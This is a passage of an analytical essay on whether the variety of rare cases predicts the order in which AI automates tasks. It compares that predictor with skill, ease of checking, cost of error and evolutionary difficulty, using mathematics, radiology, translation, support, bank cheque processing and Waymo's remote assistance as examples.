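Employment is even harder to predict. Schaal cites two 2025 studies that relied on Eloundou's scores. The Stanford study found a decline in employment among young workers in exposed occupations, and Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum found that firms adopting AI cut their early-career hiring by 22% from 2023. But Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Expertise*, warn that economists "habitually equate" exposure with job loss. Between 2000 and 2018, the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs more than doubled, while their wages fell relative to other workers'. The number of proofreaders roughly halved, and their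 relative wages rose. Autor and Thompson argue that automating the expert part of a job lets more people do it for less pay, while automating the simple part leaves fewer, better-paid experts. Employment can therefore rise in one occupation and fall in another with the same exposure score.

### Is prediction possible at all?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, thinks such predictions are "mostly impossible" and proposes three tests from history. Calculating machines, mainframes and spreadsheets should have replaced accountants early, but the number of accountants kept growing because cheaper analysis led companies to want more and different analysis. The internet barely changed how journalists work, but it destroyed the local advertising monopolies that paid them. Hardly anyone scoring occupations for "smartphone exposure" in 2005 would have included taxi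 drivers.

Evans expects the reply that such scores are right on average, for instance in ranking repetitive clerical work as most exposed. Evans answers that nobody knows whether the exceptions will be bigger than the rule. In 1995 people could correctly predict that the internet would undermine the physical distribution of media, but this affected newspapers, record companies and film studios in entirely different ways.

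History is somewhat more helpful than these examples suggest. In *Technology and Labor Markets*, Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) matched patents to descriptions of American occupations from 1850 onwards. Occupations whose tasks were, on average, more exposed to new technology had slower employment growth afterwards. The effect was weaker when only a few of an occupation's tasks were exposed, because workers could shift their effort to the others. This held across most periods. However, the study starts from patents already filed, so it explains the effects of known technologies and does not forecast new ones. Exposure of cognitive tasks was also associated with employment gains before the computer age and losses after the 1960s, which supports Evans's doubts about extending a past pattern to AI.

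A more constructive reply is that exposure scores leave out things economists could measure. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, the economist Alex Imas points to how much demand grows when prices fall and how many tasks a job contains. A firm that automates one of twenty tasks still needs the worker, but a firm that automates a job's only task saves the whole wage. Imas therefore worries more about truck drivers and warehouse workers than about management consultants, who score higher on exposure. Firms have a stronger reason to automate a job with few tasks, but having few tasks does not reduce the number of rare cases in each one, and driverless trucks and warehouse arms have been slow to arrive despite that incentive.

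Evans's historical tests mostly concern jobs, whereas the claim about rare cases concerns tasks. Someone who predicted in 1975 that computers would take over adding up columns of figures would have been right, even though the number of accountants grew. Evans also argues that nobody can write a usefully complete description of what a job involves, just as nobody could write down all the rules for recognising a cat, and this argument does apply to tasks. Such descriptions are especially likely to omit exceptions, so better raters reading the same O*NET sentences will not recover them.

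### Building a measure from records of cases

A measure of variety has to start from individual cases. Companies, insurers and regulators already keep several kinds of records that economists could use, though each kind is distorted in its own way.

| Record | What it offers | What distorts it |
|---|---|---|
| Support tickets | Nearly every case, often with notes on what the worker did | Each company labels tickets in its own way |
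| Claims codes | The same categories across many firms | Codes follow payment rules, and "other" hides the tail |
| Incident records | The harm that each event caused | Only the cases that went wrong |

Claims codes, which look like the most convenient data, can hide a long tail of rare cases. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 claims, of which 9,700 fall under 40 common codes and 300 under "other". The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next claim is a new type is the number of types seen once divided by the number of claims. No code appears only once, so the estimate is zero. If clerks read the 300 "other" claims and found 90 kinds that appeared only once, the estimate would rise to 0.9%.

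Researchers would need to sort the cases in every task by one rule, such as what the worker had to do differently, and the same team should sort the samples from every task. They could then repeat the ranking with broader and narrower types of case. A ranking that changed with every reasonable sorting would be of little use. Mouchel and colleagues recommend the same kind of check for exposure indices.

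The samples must also be the same size. The unseen share falls as a log grows, so a company with a million tickets would seem to have less varied work than one with 10,000, even if the work were identical. Drawing 10,000 cases at random from each log, several times, would remove this difference.

Incident records can instead be used to estimate what a mishandled case costs. Suppose a parcel desk has an unseen share of 0.9% and loses $60 whenever it mishandles a new type of case, while a pharmacy has an unseen share of 0.1% and loses $20,000. If each mishandled every new type, the parcel desk would lose an average of 54 cents per case and the pharmacy $20. Researchers should measure variety and harm separately so they can tell which of the two predicts automation.

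With logs from before 2020, they could then check which tasks companies have since fully automated, and whether adding variety improves predictions based on a task's wages, total spending and exposure score. About 50 of the 18,796 O*NET tasks would be enough to detect a correlation of 0.4 four times out of five, although controlling for several other properties would require somewhat more.

The main bias would come from which tasks leave records. Help desks and insurers log nearly everything, while plumbers and carers log little, and work already done on a computer is probably easier to automate. For tasks with few records, O*NET could ask workers in its surveys how often they meet a situation they have never dealt with before. Comparing new and experienced workers would then give a rough idea of how heavy the tail is. If people with one year's experience met something new every week, and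 people with ten years' experience still met something new every three weeks, the tail would be about as heavy as the power law with *s* = 2. With a thin tail, the experienced workers would meet something new only about every ten weeks.

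## Do skill, checkable answers or training data predict the order better?

Nobody has yet measured case variety from company records, so comparisons between rare cases and other predictors of automation order have to rely on rough judgments. The other main predictors are skill level, how easily people or software can check a result, how much training data exists, and what a mistake costs. Research mathematics is the hardest test for the claim that AI will take over tasks with many rare cases last, because nearly every research problem is new, yet AI has advanced faster there than in almost any other field.

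### Skill level

The argument for skill level is that tasks requiring long training usually involve a lot of knowledge and many steps of reasoning, which a machine has to master too. Within a single field, skill level predicts the order fairly well. In mathematics, according to Williams, an AI model first settled a somewhat famous problem, the Erdős unit distance conjecture, in May 2026. The Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, followed in September and the Riemann hypothesis in November.

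Skill predicts the order badly across fields. Erdil (2024) points out in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at outlining every cat in a photograph until the 2010s. Amazon's robots took over some warehouse jobs years before others that need the same training.

How hard a task is for people was also a poor guide to how soon AI would reach the top of mathematics. Not long before the Riemann proof, Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Skilled forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

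### Tasks that a machine can practise

*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) argues that the best predictor of which tasks will be automated has changed. In the 1980s it was whether a programmer could specify the steps of a task, as with typing or bookkeeping. Now it is whether someone can check the result, because a neural network can then practise. To practise, the system must be able to start again after each attempt and make many attempts efficiently, and a program must be able to score each one. Training then strengthens whatever scored well. Without these conditions, developers have to hope that abilities learned on other tasks carry over, or train the system to imitate recorded examples, which Karpathy considers weaker.

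A self-driving car cannot practise crashing on real roads. A simulator provides all three conditions, but only for the dangers that it reproduces realistically.

*Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, an AI-written talk summary posted by Karpathy (2026), multiplies verifiability by three other factors: how much attention AI companies give a task in training, how well the data covers it, and its economic value. It gives the example of chess, at which GPT-4 may have improved partly because its training included many more games. These extra factors make the theory more realistic but harder to test, because companies tend to train on tasks that are easy to check, so the factors rise together.

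Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, approach checking from its price. They give each task a cost of automating it and a cost of verifying the result:

cost to automate = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*))

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

In the first formula, *H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is companies' private knowledge. In the second, *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience and *t* is the time before a mistake becomes apparent, which is milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling and years for a bad investment in a start-up.

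Experience speeds up checking, but it also raises the wage. Suppose a mistake takes an hour to become apparent. A novice with an experience score of 1 who earns $50 an hour checks the work for $50. An expert with a score of 4 checks it in a quarter of the time, which costs $37.50 if the expert earns $150 an hour and $75 if the expert earns $300.

Automating a task is worthwhile when it costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. Checking the work is worthwhile when it costs less than the user is willing to spend on safety. Catalini and colleagues use these two conditions to sort tasks into four zones.

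| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

In the model, the order in which tasks become cheap to automate depends only on their complexity, because computing power and knowledge are the same for every task. A task twice as complex as another becomes cheap to automate one doubling of computing power later. The cost of checking has no effect on this order. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use AI in the runaway risk zone anyway, because the companies keep the profit while others bear much of the risk. Expensive checking therefore makes automation dangerous in this model but doesn't necessarily delay it.

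In the model, rare cases are part of the work that stays with people, which includes noticing and handling events that existing metrics do not cover. The paper is theoretical and does not test the two costs against a record of which tasks companies automated first.

### Moravec's paradox

Moravec's paradox is that machines often struggle with what people find easy. The roboticist Hans Moravec, for whom it is named, attributed it to evolution having had longer to improve perception and movement than formal reasoning. Erdil, then writing for Epoch AI, extends this to predict which tasks AI will take over first.

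Erdil puts the information in the human genome at about 400 megabytes and the storage needed for the strengths of all the brain's connections at about 100 terabytes, 250,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to contain a person's skills and can only encode a design for a brain that learns well.

Erdil estimates that a brain performs between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations before the age of about 30. Leading AI systems use at least as much computation in training and far more data. Where they still do worse than people, the brain must have a better way of learning. Evolution is most likely to have found one for skills that are old and greatly affected survival, such as seeing and moving, while mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same. Large amounts of data can also make up for a worse way of learning. This helps AI with language, because a model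 can train on far more text than anyone could read.

In December 2024 Erdil predicted that AI would take over the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering and digital art relatively early, along with parts of senior management. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons would come later. Progress in mathematics and software has since matched this prediction, and so has the slow progress of warehouse robots. The theory does little to explain why self-driving taxis came before self-driving trucks, because driving either one takes much the same eyesight and reactions.

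The training data explanation also overlaps with the claim about rare cases. Learning from very few examples may be one of the brain's advantages, and a driver needs that ability when a loose horse appears. If so, variety delays the automation of physical work partly because machines lack this ability, and better learning methods would make both training data and rare cases weaker predictors.

### The cost of a mistake and the money at stake

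A company gains from automating a case if the saving exceeds the expected cost of the extra mistakes. If it saves *g* on each case and each mistake costs *L*, the AI's failure rate can be up to *g*/*L* higher than that of its human staff.

Suppose automation saves $2 per case. If a mistake costs $40, the company can accept five extra failures in every 100 cases. If a mistake costs $40,000, it can accept only one in 20,000. Meeting that stricter standard takes 1,000 times as many cases with a thin tail of rare cases, and a million times as many with the power-law tail at *s* = 2. The cost of mistakes therefore determines how much a long tail matters, and AI can take over tasks with cheap mistakes early, however varied they are.

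Social media posts vary widely, but wrongly removing one usually does little harm. Machines make 94% of moderation decisions at Facebook and 98% at Instagram, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*.

High pay for a task gives companies a reason to automate it, but pay by itself is a weak predictor of the order in which AI takes over tasks. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, and demand for radiologists was still growing. Employers spend far less on research mathematicians, yet AI companies put great effort into mathematics, for reasons such as prestige and the hope that better reasoning would help with other tasks.

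### Why novelty did little harm in mathematics

If variety alone determined the order, as in the tail model, AI would take over research mathematics last. Nearly every problem is the only one of its type, so the unseen share stays close to 100% no matter how many problems a system has solved.

The difference is that software can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge released on 20 November 2026 was 17 million lines long. Within a day, dozens of people had confirmed that it compiled, and several independent checkers had accepted it. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, according to the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Another checked the entire proof in less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's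 *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

People still had to check that the statement proved was really the Riemann hypothesis, but that statement is only a few lines long and experts had already vetted it. The proof is harder to understand. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

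This ease of checking comes from the format, as a rival draft proof shows. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote 900 pages on the Riemann hypothesis without AI assistance, and Williams reported that mathematicians were still working through them four days after Alpöge's announcement. They had certified Alpöge's much longer proof in one day.

Until recently, translating a proof into Lean was too slow to help much. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours, or 800 hours a page, to formalise OpenAI's 166-page proof on the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI finished in 17 hours. The estimate depends on a guess about how much denser research papers are than textbooks, but even if it is ten times too high, people would have needed more than 13,000 hours. Mathematicians now also use the check to decide what to publish. Tristan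 Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on a rival result, released three theorems and held back a fourth because Lean had not finished verifying it, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026).

When answers are easy to check, a failed attempt wastes only computing time. According to the essay *Who verifies the verifier?*, Google DeepMind's proof-searching agent proved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems it tried, at a few hundred dollars per problem. At $300 per problem, each proof would have cost about $12,000, including the failures. Although a taxi that completed 2.5% of its trips would be worthless, an agent that solves 2.5% of the open problems it tries is useful because nobody has to act on its failures.

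The quality of the check matters most when success is rare. Suppose a system's answer is right with probability *q*, and the checker accepts every right answer but also lets through a share *m* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is then

(1 − *q*)*m* / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*m*)

At *q* = 2.5%, 66% of the accepted answers would be wrong if the checker missed one wrong answer in 20, and about 4% if it missed one in 1,000. A proof checker misses practically none. The novelty of the problems would do much more harm if tired human referees had to check hundreds of long, plausible proofs instead.

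New problems in mathematics also follow the same rules of proof as old ones, so a model can practise on millions of old problems and apply the same standard of correctness to a new one. A self-driving car has no such standard for a traffic officer's unfamiliar gesture, and it has to interpret the gesture correctly before it moves.

Checks are less complete in software engineering, because tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. Karpathy describes an app in which an AI agent matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address. This usually works, but it fails when a customer pays with one address and logs in with another. A test that included only customers who use one address would pass. Rare cases can therefore still cause trouble in an easily checked task when the check omits them, as it did here.

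### Radiology

Radiology training programmes were offering a record number of places in 2025, even though the American regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology by then, according to Works in Progress. Reading medical scans had seemed an ideal task for AI, since the images are digital and researchers can score the answers, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a government projection that radiologists' employment will grow 5% from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

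Employment is an indirect measure of how much image reading AI has taken over, because radiologists also do other work. In a 2012 study they spent only 36% of their time reading images. But AI had taken over little of the reading either, and the tools' limits partly fit the claim that AI takes over tasks with many rare cases last. Most models look for one finding in one type of scan. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of scans. Training sets usually leave out blurred images, odd angles and uncertain diagnoses. One model labelled surgical staples as bleeding.

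Some of the weakness comes from failing to generalise across common cases. A model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply its training data, sometimes only because the equipment differs. The scans that cause this drop are ordinary for the new hospital.

Mistakes in radiology are also hard to spot. A missed cancer may not become apparent for years, so the cost of checking is high in the model of Catalini and colleagues. Curtis Langlotz of Stanford University says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection tools can even slow radiologists down, because someone has to sort true alarms from false ones.

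Older experiments found that people were bad at checking software's output. In a 2004 trial, specialists reading mammograms with computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while another group found 68% in the same films without prompts. Many of those using prompts seem to have assumed that a film without one showed no cancer. That software was far more primitive than today's, but Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes the same danger with modern tools.

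Errors are expensive for whoever signs the report. Diagnostic mistakes account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and some insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, partly because one faulty program can harm many patients. The FDA requires evidence that an autonomous tool will refuse scans outside its competence before clearing it. IDx-DR, which looks for eye damage from diabetes, met that standard by accepting only adults who had not already been diagnosed with such damage and who had two sharp photographs of the back of the eye.

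Breast screening has changed a lot since then. Most of these scans show nothing wrong, and many European programmes pay two radiologists to read each one. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) reports that in a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI read the scans first, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, with no more false alarms. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports on a Norwegian study of 30,724 past examinations, which estimated that sending only high-risk scans to a radiologist would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

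In September 2026 the company Vara received European certification for software that reports normal breast scans without a radiologist reviewing them, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). The certificate covers 32 countries, but it does not show how many clinics use the software. A British trial with 700,000 women is testing whether AI can replace the second reader of mammograms (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

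Software also does some narrow jobs alone on chest X-rays. Oxipit's ChestLink received European certification in 2022 to report normal X-rays without a radiologist, and the World Health Organization has accepted software in place of human readers for tuberculosis screening since 2021. AI that drafts reports on many findings at once is at an earlier stage. In June 2026 the FDA gave breakthrough device designation to Aidoc's chest X-ray tool, which covers more than 100 findings (Reuter, 2026, *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays*). The designation speeds up review but does not clear the tool for sale. Harrison.ai says a similar tool received the same designation in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 2026).

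### Translation and customer support

Translation also fits poorly with the claim that rare cases predict the order. Most long sentences have never been written before, yet Google said in 2016 that its free service was translating more than 100 billion words a day, far more than people could check. Checkable answers do not explain this well either, because a reader who needs a translation usually cannot judge it. Training data explains it better, because parliaments and international organisations have published millions of sentences in several languages.

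The harm a mistake could do explains which translations still go to people. A clumsy translation of a hotel review does its reader little harm, while an error in a contract or a medicine leaflet can be serious and hard to notice. All three need similar skills to translate, and none is very repetitive. Variety also matters. Canada's public weather bulletins used a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and a system called METEO translated them from English into French from the late 1970s, decades before machines could handle ordinary prose.

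In customer support, AI has taken over common questions faster than unusual ones. The payments company Klarna said in early 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer service chats in its first month. In 2025 it began hiring people for support again, after its chief executive admitted that quality had suffered. Unusual questions that the AI handled badly could explain the return to hiring, but so could customers preferring to speak to a person.

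Mistakes in customer support usually cost little. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars because its chatbot had given wrong advice about bereavement fares. That amount will not stop an airline from using a chatbot, though making the same error with thousands of passengers might.

### Eight tasks compared

The table rates eight tasks on the predictors. The "Perception and movement" rating represents Erdil's account, because it shows how much a task depends on skills that evolution has had a long time to improve.

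| Task | Skill | Case variety | Ease of checking | Cost of error | Perception and movement | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | High | High | High | Low | Low | Far: AI proves major open problems, people choose the questions |
| Translation | High | High | Medium | Low | Low | Far: machines alone for everyday reading, people for official texts |
| Software engineering | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Partway: agents finish jobs of several days, people review them |
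| Customer support | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Partway: AI answers common questions, people take many others |
| City taxi driving | Low | High | Medium | High | High | Partway: driverless in 15 cities, with remote staff |
| Radiology reading | High | High | Low | High | Medium | Early: AI works alone on a few narrow jobs |
| Motorway trucking | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High | Early: a few driverless routes |
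| Warehouse picking | Low | High | High | Low | High | Early: robots do a small share |

All the ratings are judgments, and anyone making them now knows how the tasks turned out. The ratings for case variety are the most disputable because records are lacking, and those for skill are the least, since skill roughly follows the length of training. The last column is based on good evidence for driving, warehouses and radiology, but on rough judgment for translation and support.

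In 21 pairs of tasks, AI is further along on one task than on the other. The next table shows how often each predictor puts that task first.

| Prediction | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with little perception and movement go first | 14 | 1 | 6 |
| Tasks with cheap mistakes go first | 12 | 2 | 7 |
| Tasks that are easy to check go first | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Low-skill tasks go first | 4 | 10 | 7 |
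| Tasks with little variety go first | 2 | 6 | 13 |

Erdil's account orders the tasks best, with the cost of error a close second. Erdil's account makes only one mistake, putting radiology before taxis. The cost predictor makes two, both involving warehouse picking, where errors do little harm but human hands are hard to imitate. The gap between the two predictors is too small to mean much. If translation errors were rated medium instead of low, the cost predictor would get 11 right and 4 wrong.

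Skill predicts the order better if we assume that high-skill tasks are automated first, which gives 10 right and 4 wrong. This does not mean that high skill itself makes a task likely to be automated early, because three of the four high-skill tasks consist of text and symbols that a computer can handle directly, while most of the other tasks take place in the physical world.

Case variety ranks last as a predictor, but its 13 ties make this comparison a weak test of it. Six of the eight tasks are rated high in variety, and a three-step scale cannot distinguish a tail of 500 kinds of rare case from one of 500,000.

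### Tasks where mistakes are costly or hard to spot

Given the example of mathematics, the claim about rare cases may need to be limited to tasks in which errors do serious harm or go unnoticed. This limit is reasonable, but it also excludes the tasks where the claim fails worst, so it needs separate evidence.

Of the eight tasks, errors are most serious in radiology, taxi driving and trucking. Even among these three, ranking by variety puts taxis and trucks in the wrong order. The modified claim, which counts only the rare cases that a vehicle cannot handle by stopping safely, gets the order right, but that modification was based on driving.

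Comparisons within radiology fit the restricted claim better. Skill, pay and legal risk differ less between jobs within radiology than between occupations. AI first worked alone on photographs of the eye, looking for one disease under strict conditions. It has since taken on tuberculosis screening and gained permission to report normal chest X-rays and breast scans. It still only drafts reports that cover all of the 100 or more findings a chest X-ray can show. The order runs from narrow questions to varied ones, as the claim predicts.

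The amount of training data could produce the same order, because developers have the most labelled examples of normal scans and common diseases and few of rare cases. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to compare a type of scan that is seldom used but looks much the same every time with one that is very common but can show almost anything, such as an emergency scan of the whole body. AI should take over the seldom-used scan first if variety matters more, and the emergency scan first if the amount of data matters more.

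## What happens when rare cases are passed to people or designed out?

Some software reports normal chest X-rays on its own and leaves the rest to a radiologist. A company can therefore automate much of a task with a long tail of rare cases before a system can handle all of them. It can send the exceptions to people (exception handling). It can limit the conditions in which the system may work (its operating domain) to exclude many rare cases. Or it can rebuild the workplace so that the rare cases stop occurring.

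### The arithmetic of exceptions

Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a day and each takes a person 6 minutes, or 100 hours of work in total. An AI system settles 90% of the cases and passes the other 100 to people. These exceptions tend to take longer. If each takes 15 minutes, people spend 25 hours a day on them, three-quarters less than before.

This works only if the system can identify the 100 cases to pass on. If it can't, people have to check every case. At 2 minutes each, that adds about 33 hours and brings the total to 58.

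| Arrangement | Human work per day |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 100 hours |
| AI settles 90% and passes on the exceptions | 25 hours |
| The same, but AI also passes on 100 ordinary cases by mistake | 35 hours |
| AI settles 90%, and people check every case | 58 hours |
| AI settles every case correctly, but people still check each one | 33 hours |

If the work takes 58 hours, an AI that learned to solve every exception would save 25 of them with people still checking. An AI that solved no more exceptions than before, but always recognised them, would save 33. Recognising exceptions therefore matters as much as solving them. An overcautious system can also still save time, since 100 false alarms at 6 minutes each add only 10 hours.

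Missed exceptions are the harder problem. Suppose the system wrongly settles 5 of the day's 100 exceptions. Checking every case costs about $1,000 a day at $30 an hour, so even if the checkers catch all five mistakes, checking saves money only when a mistake costs more than $200. The office could check a random sample to estimate how common the mistakes are, but most of them would remain.

### Why firms send problems upwards

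Companies passed exceptions to managers long before AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) quotes Alfred Sloan, a head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

The economist Luis Garicano explained the pattern in 2000 with a model of what economists now call a knowledge hierarchy. Learning takes time, so it isn't worth it for everyone to learn to solve rare problems. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest to specialists, who see the rare ones often enough to justify learning about them.

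A simple version shows how much work one specialist can support. Suppose each worker meets one problem an hour and solves a share *z* of them, and a specialist needs *h* hours to help with each of the others. One specialist can then support

*n* = 1 / (*h* × (1 − *z*))

workers. If help takes a quarter of an hour and workers solve 90% of their problems, *n* is 40. If they solve 95%, it is 80. Each nine of reliability multiplies the number by ten.

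Ide and Talamàs added AI to the model as computing power that firms can turn into any number of equally knowledgeable agents. If the agents know about as much as ordinary workers, they take over routine work and some workers move up to handle exceptions. The least knowledgeable people lose out, because they compete with AI and the best specialists now spend their time supporting it. If the agents know as much as the specialists, the least knowledgeable people ask AI for help instead, and some specialists move down into routine work. So in this model, people keep handling the exceptions only while AI knows less than the specialists.

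The model ranks problems by difficulty, so whoever can solve a hard one can solve all the easier ones. AI doesn't fit that ranking well, because a system that can prove a theorem may be unable to pick up a soft toy. *The Turing Valley* (2024) uses two kinds of knowledge instead of a single scale. A problem requires *x*₁ of one kind and *x*₂ of the other, and someone with knowledge *z*₁ and *z*₂ solves it only if *z*₁ ≥ *x*₁ and *z*₂ ≥ *x*₂.

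A parcel claim might require a score of 0.8 on contract terms and 0.7 on how the local depot works. An AI with 0.9 and 0.3 can't settle it alone, and neither can a clerk with 0.4 and 0.9, but together they can. Other claims may be too hard for the AI but easy for the clerk. If the office's 100 exceptions were all like that and took people the usual 6 minutes each, 10 hours of work would remain instead of 25.

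### A bank that computerised its cheques

The best measured office example comes from *Upstairs, Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002), a study of a large American bank under the pseudonym Cabot Bank. Its customers deposited 2.8 million cheques a day. A department on the ground floor processed the ordinary cheques. The floor above handled exceptions, about 3% of the total, such as overdrafts, stop-payment requests, suspected fraud and cheques large enough to need a signature check.

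In 1994 the bank began photographing its cheques and using software to read the amounts. By 1999 the software could read about 57% of them, and people typed in the rest. When the software misread an amount, staff or customers found the mistake later, and correcting it took a lot of work. When it rejected an amount it had read correctly, somebody still had to type it in. The bank adjusted how cautious the software was to keep the total cost of processing as low as possible.

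Although software was reading more than half the amounts, the ground floor's staff fell only from 67 people per million cheques in 1988 to 53 in 1998. Of those 53, 16 spent their time removing staples and paper clips and turning the cheques to face the same way. This work is very uniform and nearly anyone can do it without training, but it stayed with people because it required manual dexterity.

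Upstairs, 650 clerks dealt with 65,000 exceptions a day in 1994, and each clerk handled a single type. A customer short of money might write several cheques and then try to stop them, which could produce an overdraft, a stopped payment and a signature check for the same cheque. Three clerks would each hunt for that cheque in a large box, and none would see the whole problem.

The bank then gave each clerk a block of accounts and responsibility for every exception in them. This cut the number of clerks to 530 before the photographs were available upstairs. A year after they arrived, it was 470. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came from reorganising the work. *Upstairs Downstairs* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2002), a shorter account in the Boston Fed's magazine, adds that the bank started to recruit college graduates for these jobs. Average pay rose from $10.64 an hour to $13.50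 in constant dollars.

By 1998, 148 people processed 2.8 million cheques a day downstairs while 470 people upstairs worked on 65,000 exceptions. About three-quarters of the staff handled 2% or 3% of the cheques, and an exception took nearly 140 times as much labour as an ordinary cheque.

The exceptions that clerks kept came in only a handful of broad types, so a long tail of rare cases is not the obvious reason they kept them. This makes the example weaker support than it first appears for the view that rare cases stay with people. Autor and colleagues argue that clerks kept the exceptions because dealing with overdrafts and doubtful signatures was not routine work, so programmers could not write rules for it. However, each type may have included many different situations, and the published figures don't show how many.

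### Remote assistants for driverless cars

Waymo's cars pass rare cases to people by radio. When a car's software has low confidence about what to do, it sends a request to a remote assistant, whose advice it can accept or reject. The assistants do not steer, and they do not watch the cars continuously.

Waymo last published a staff count in February 2026, when about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 (*Advice, not control*, 2026). The fleet has since grown to 4,488 cars, which would need about 105 assistants at the same ratio. If Waymo still has 70 on duty, each now covers 64 cars.

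By a rough calculation, remote assistance takes about 4% of the hours that human drivers would have worked. Keeping 70 assistants on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week. The cars were driving more than 4 million miles a week, which would take human drivers about 267,000 hours at an average of 15 miles an hour. With more than 400,000 rides a week, remote assistance comes to less than two minutes per ride, including the time assistants spend waiting for questions.

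These figures don't measure how often the cars need help. Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies that question, and all refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Of the seven, only Waymo used assistants abroad. They made up half its remote staff and had to hold a local driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office considers this a safety risk and cites the January case in which an assistant's wrong answer sent a car past a school bus, though the NTSB's account doesn't establish where that assistant was.

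A driverless service needs more than remote assistance. People also clean and repair the cars, deal with customers and go out to stuck vehicles. *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* (Salvador, 2026) reports on a 2024 study by Leah Kaplan and two co-authors, who modelled these jobs using observations of commercial services and interviews with 27 experts. They estimated that replacing ordinary taxis with robotaxis would cut frontline jobs by 57% to 76%. So about a quarter or more of the jobs might remain even if cars hardly ever needed remote help, and most of those jobs would not involve rare driving situations.

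### When exceptions arrive together

A ratio of one assistant to 43 cars works only if the cars request help at different times. One Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from an assistant. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a reply, and Waymo paused its service in the area (Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)).

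Assistants can have a light workload on nearly every day of the year and still be suddenly overwhelmed during a power outage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 assistants each need a minute per request, so they can answer 4,200 an hour. If 800 cars each meet a dark signal every two minutes and ask about one signal in ten, they send 2,400 requests an hour and nobody waits long. If they ask about one in five, they send 4,800, and the queue grows by 600 every hour until the power returns or the cars stop driving.

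The stranded cars also got in one another's way. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Human-driven taxis would have been congested too, but each would have had a driver to decide how to move.

Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. The cars now have to handle more themselves, which exception handling was supposed to avoid. If a kind of rare case can affect the whole fleet at once, a company needs either far more staff than on an average day or cars that can handle the problem without help.

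### Restricting the domain

An operating domain sorts cases in advance. Under a rule such as "no roads with a raised risk of flooding", the car doesn't have to recognise an exception when it reaches one. The company only has to know which conditions tend to cause trouble.

However, such rules also exclude ordinary cases. Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes roughly once in 2 million miles of driving, by the earlier estimate. But when California ordered the company off the state's freeways (KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026)), Waymo lost all its freeway trips there, nearly all of which would have been uneventful.

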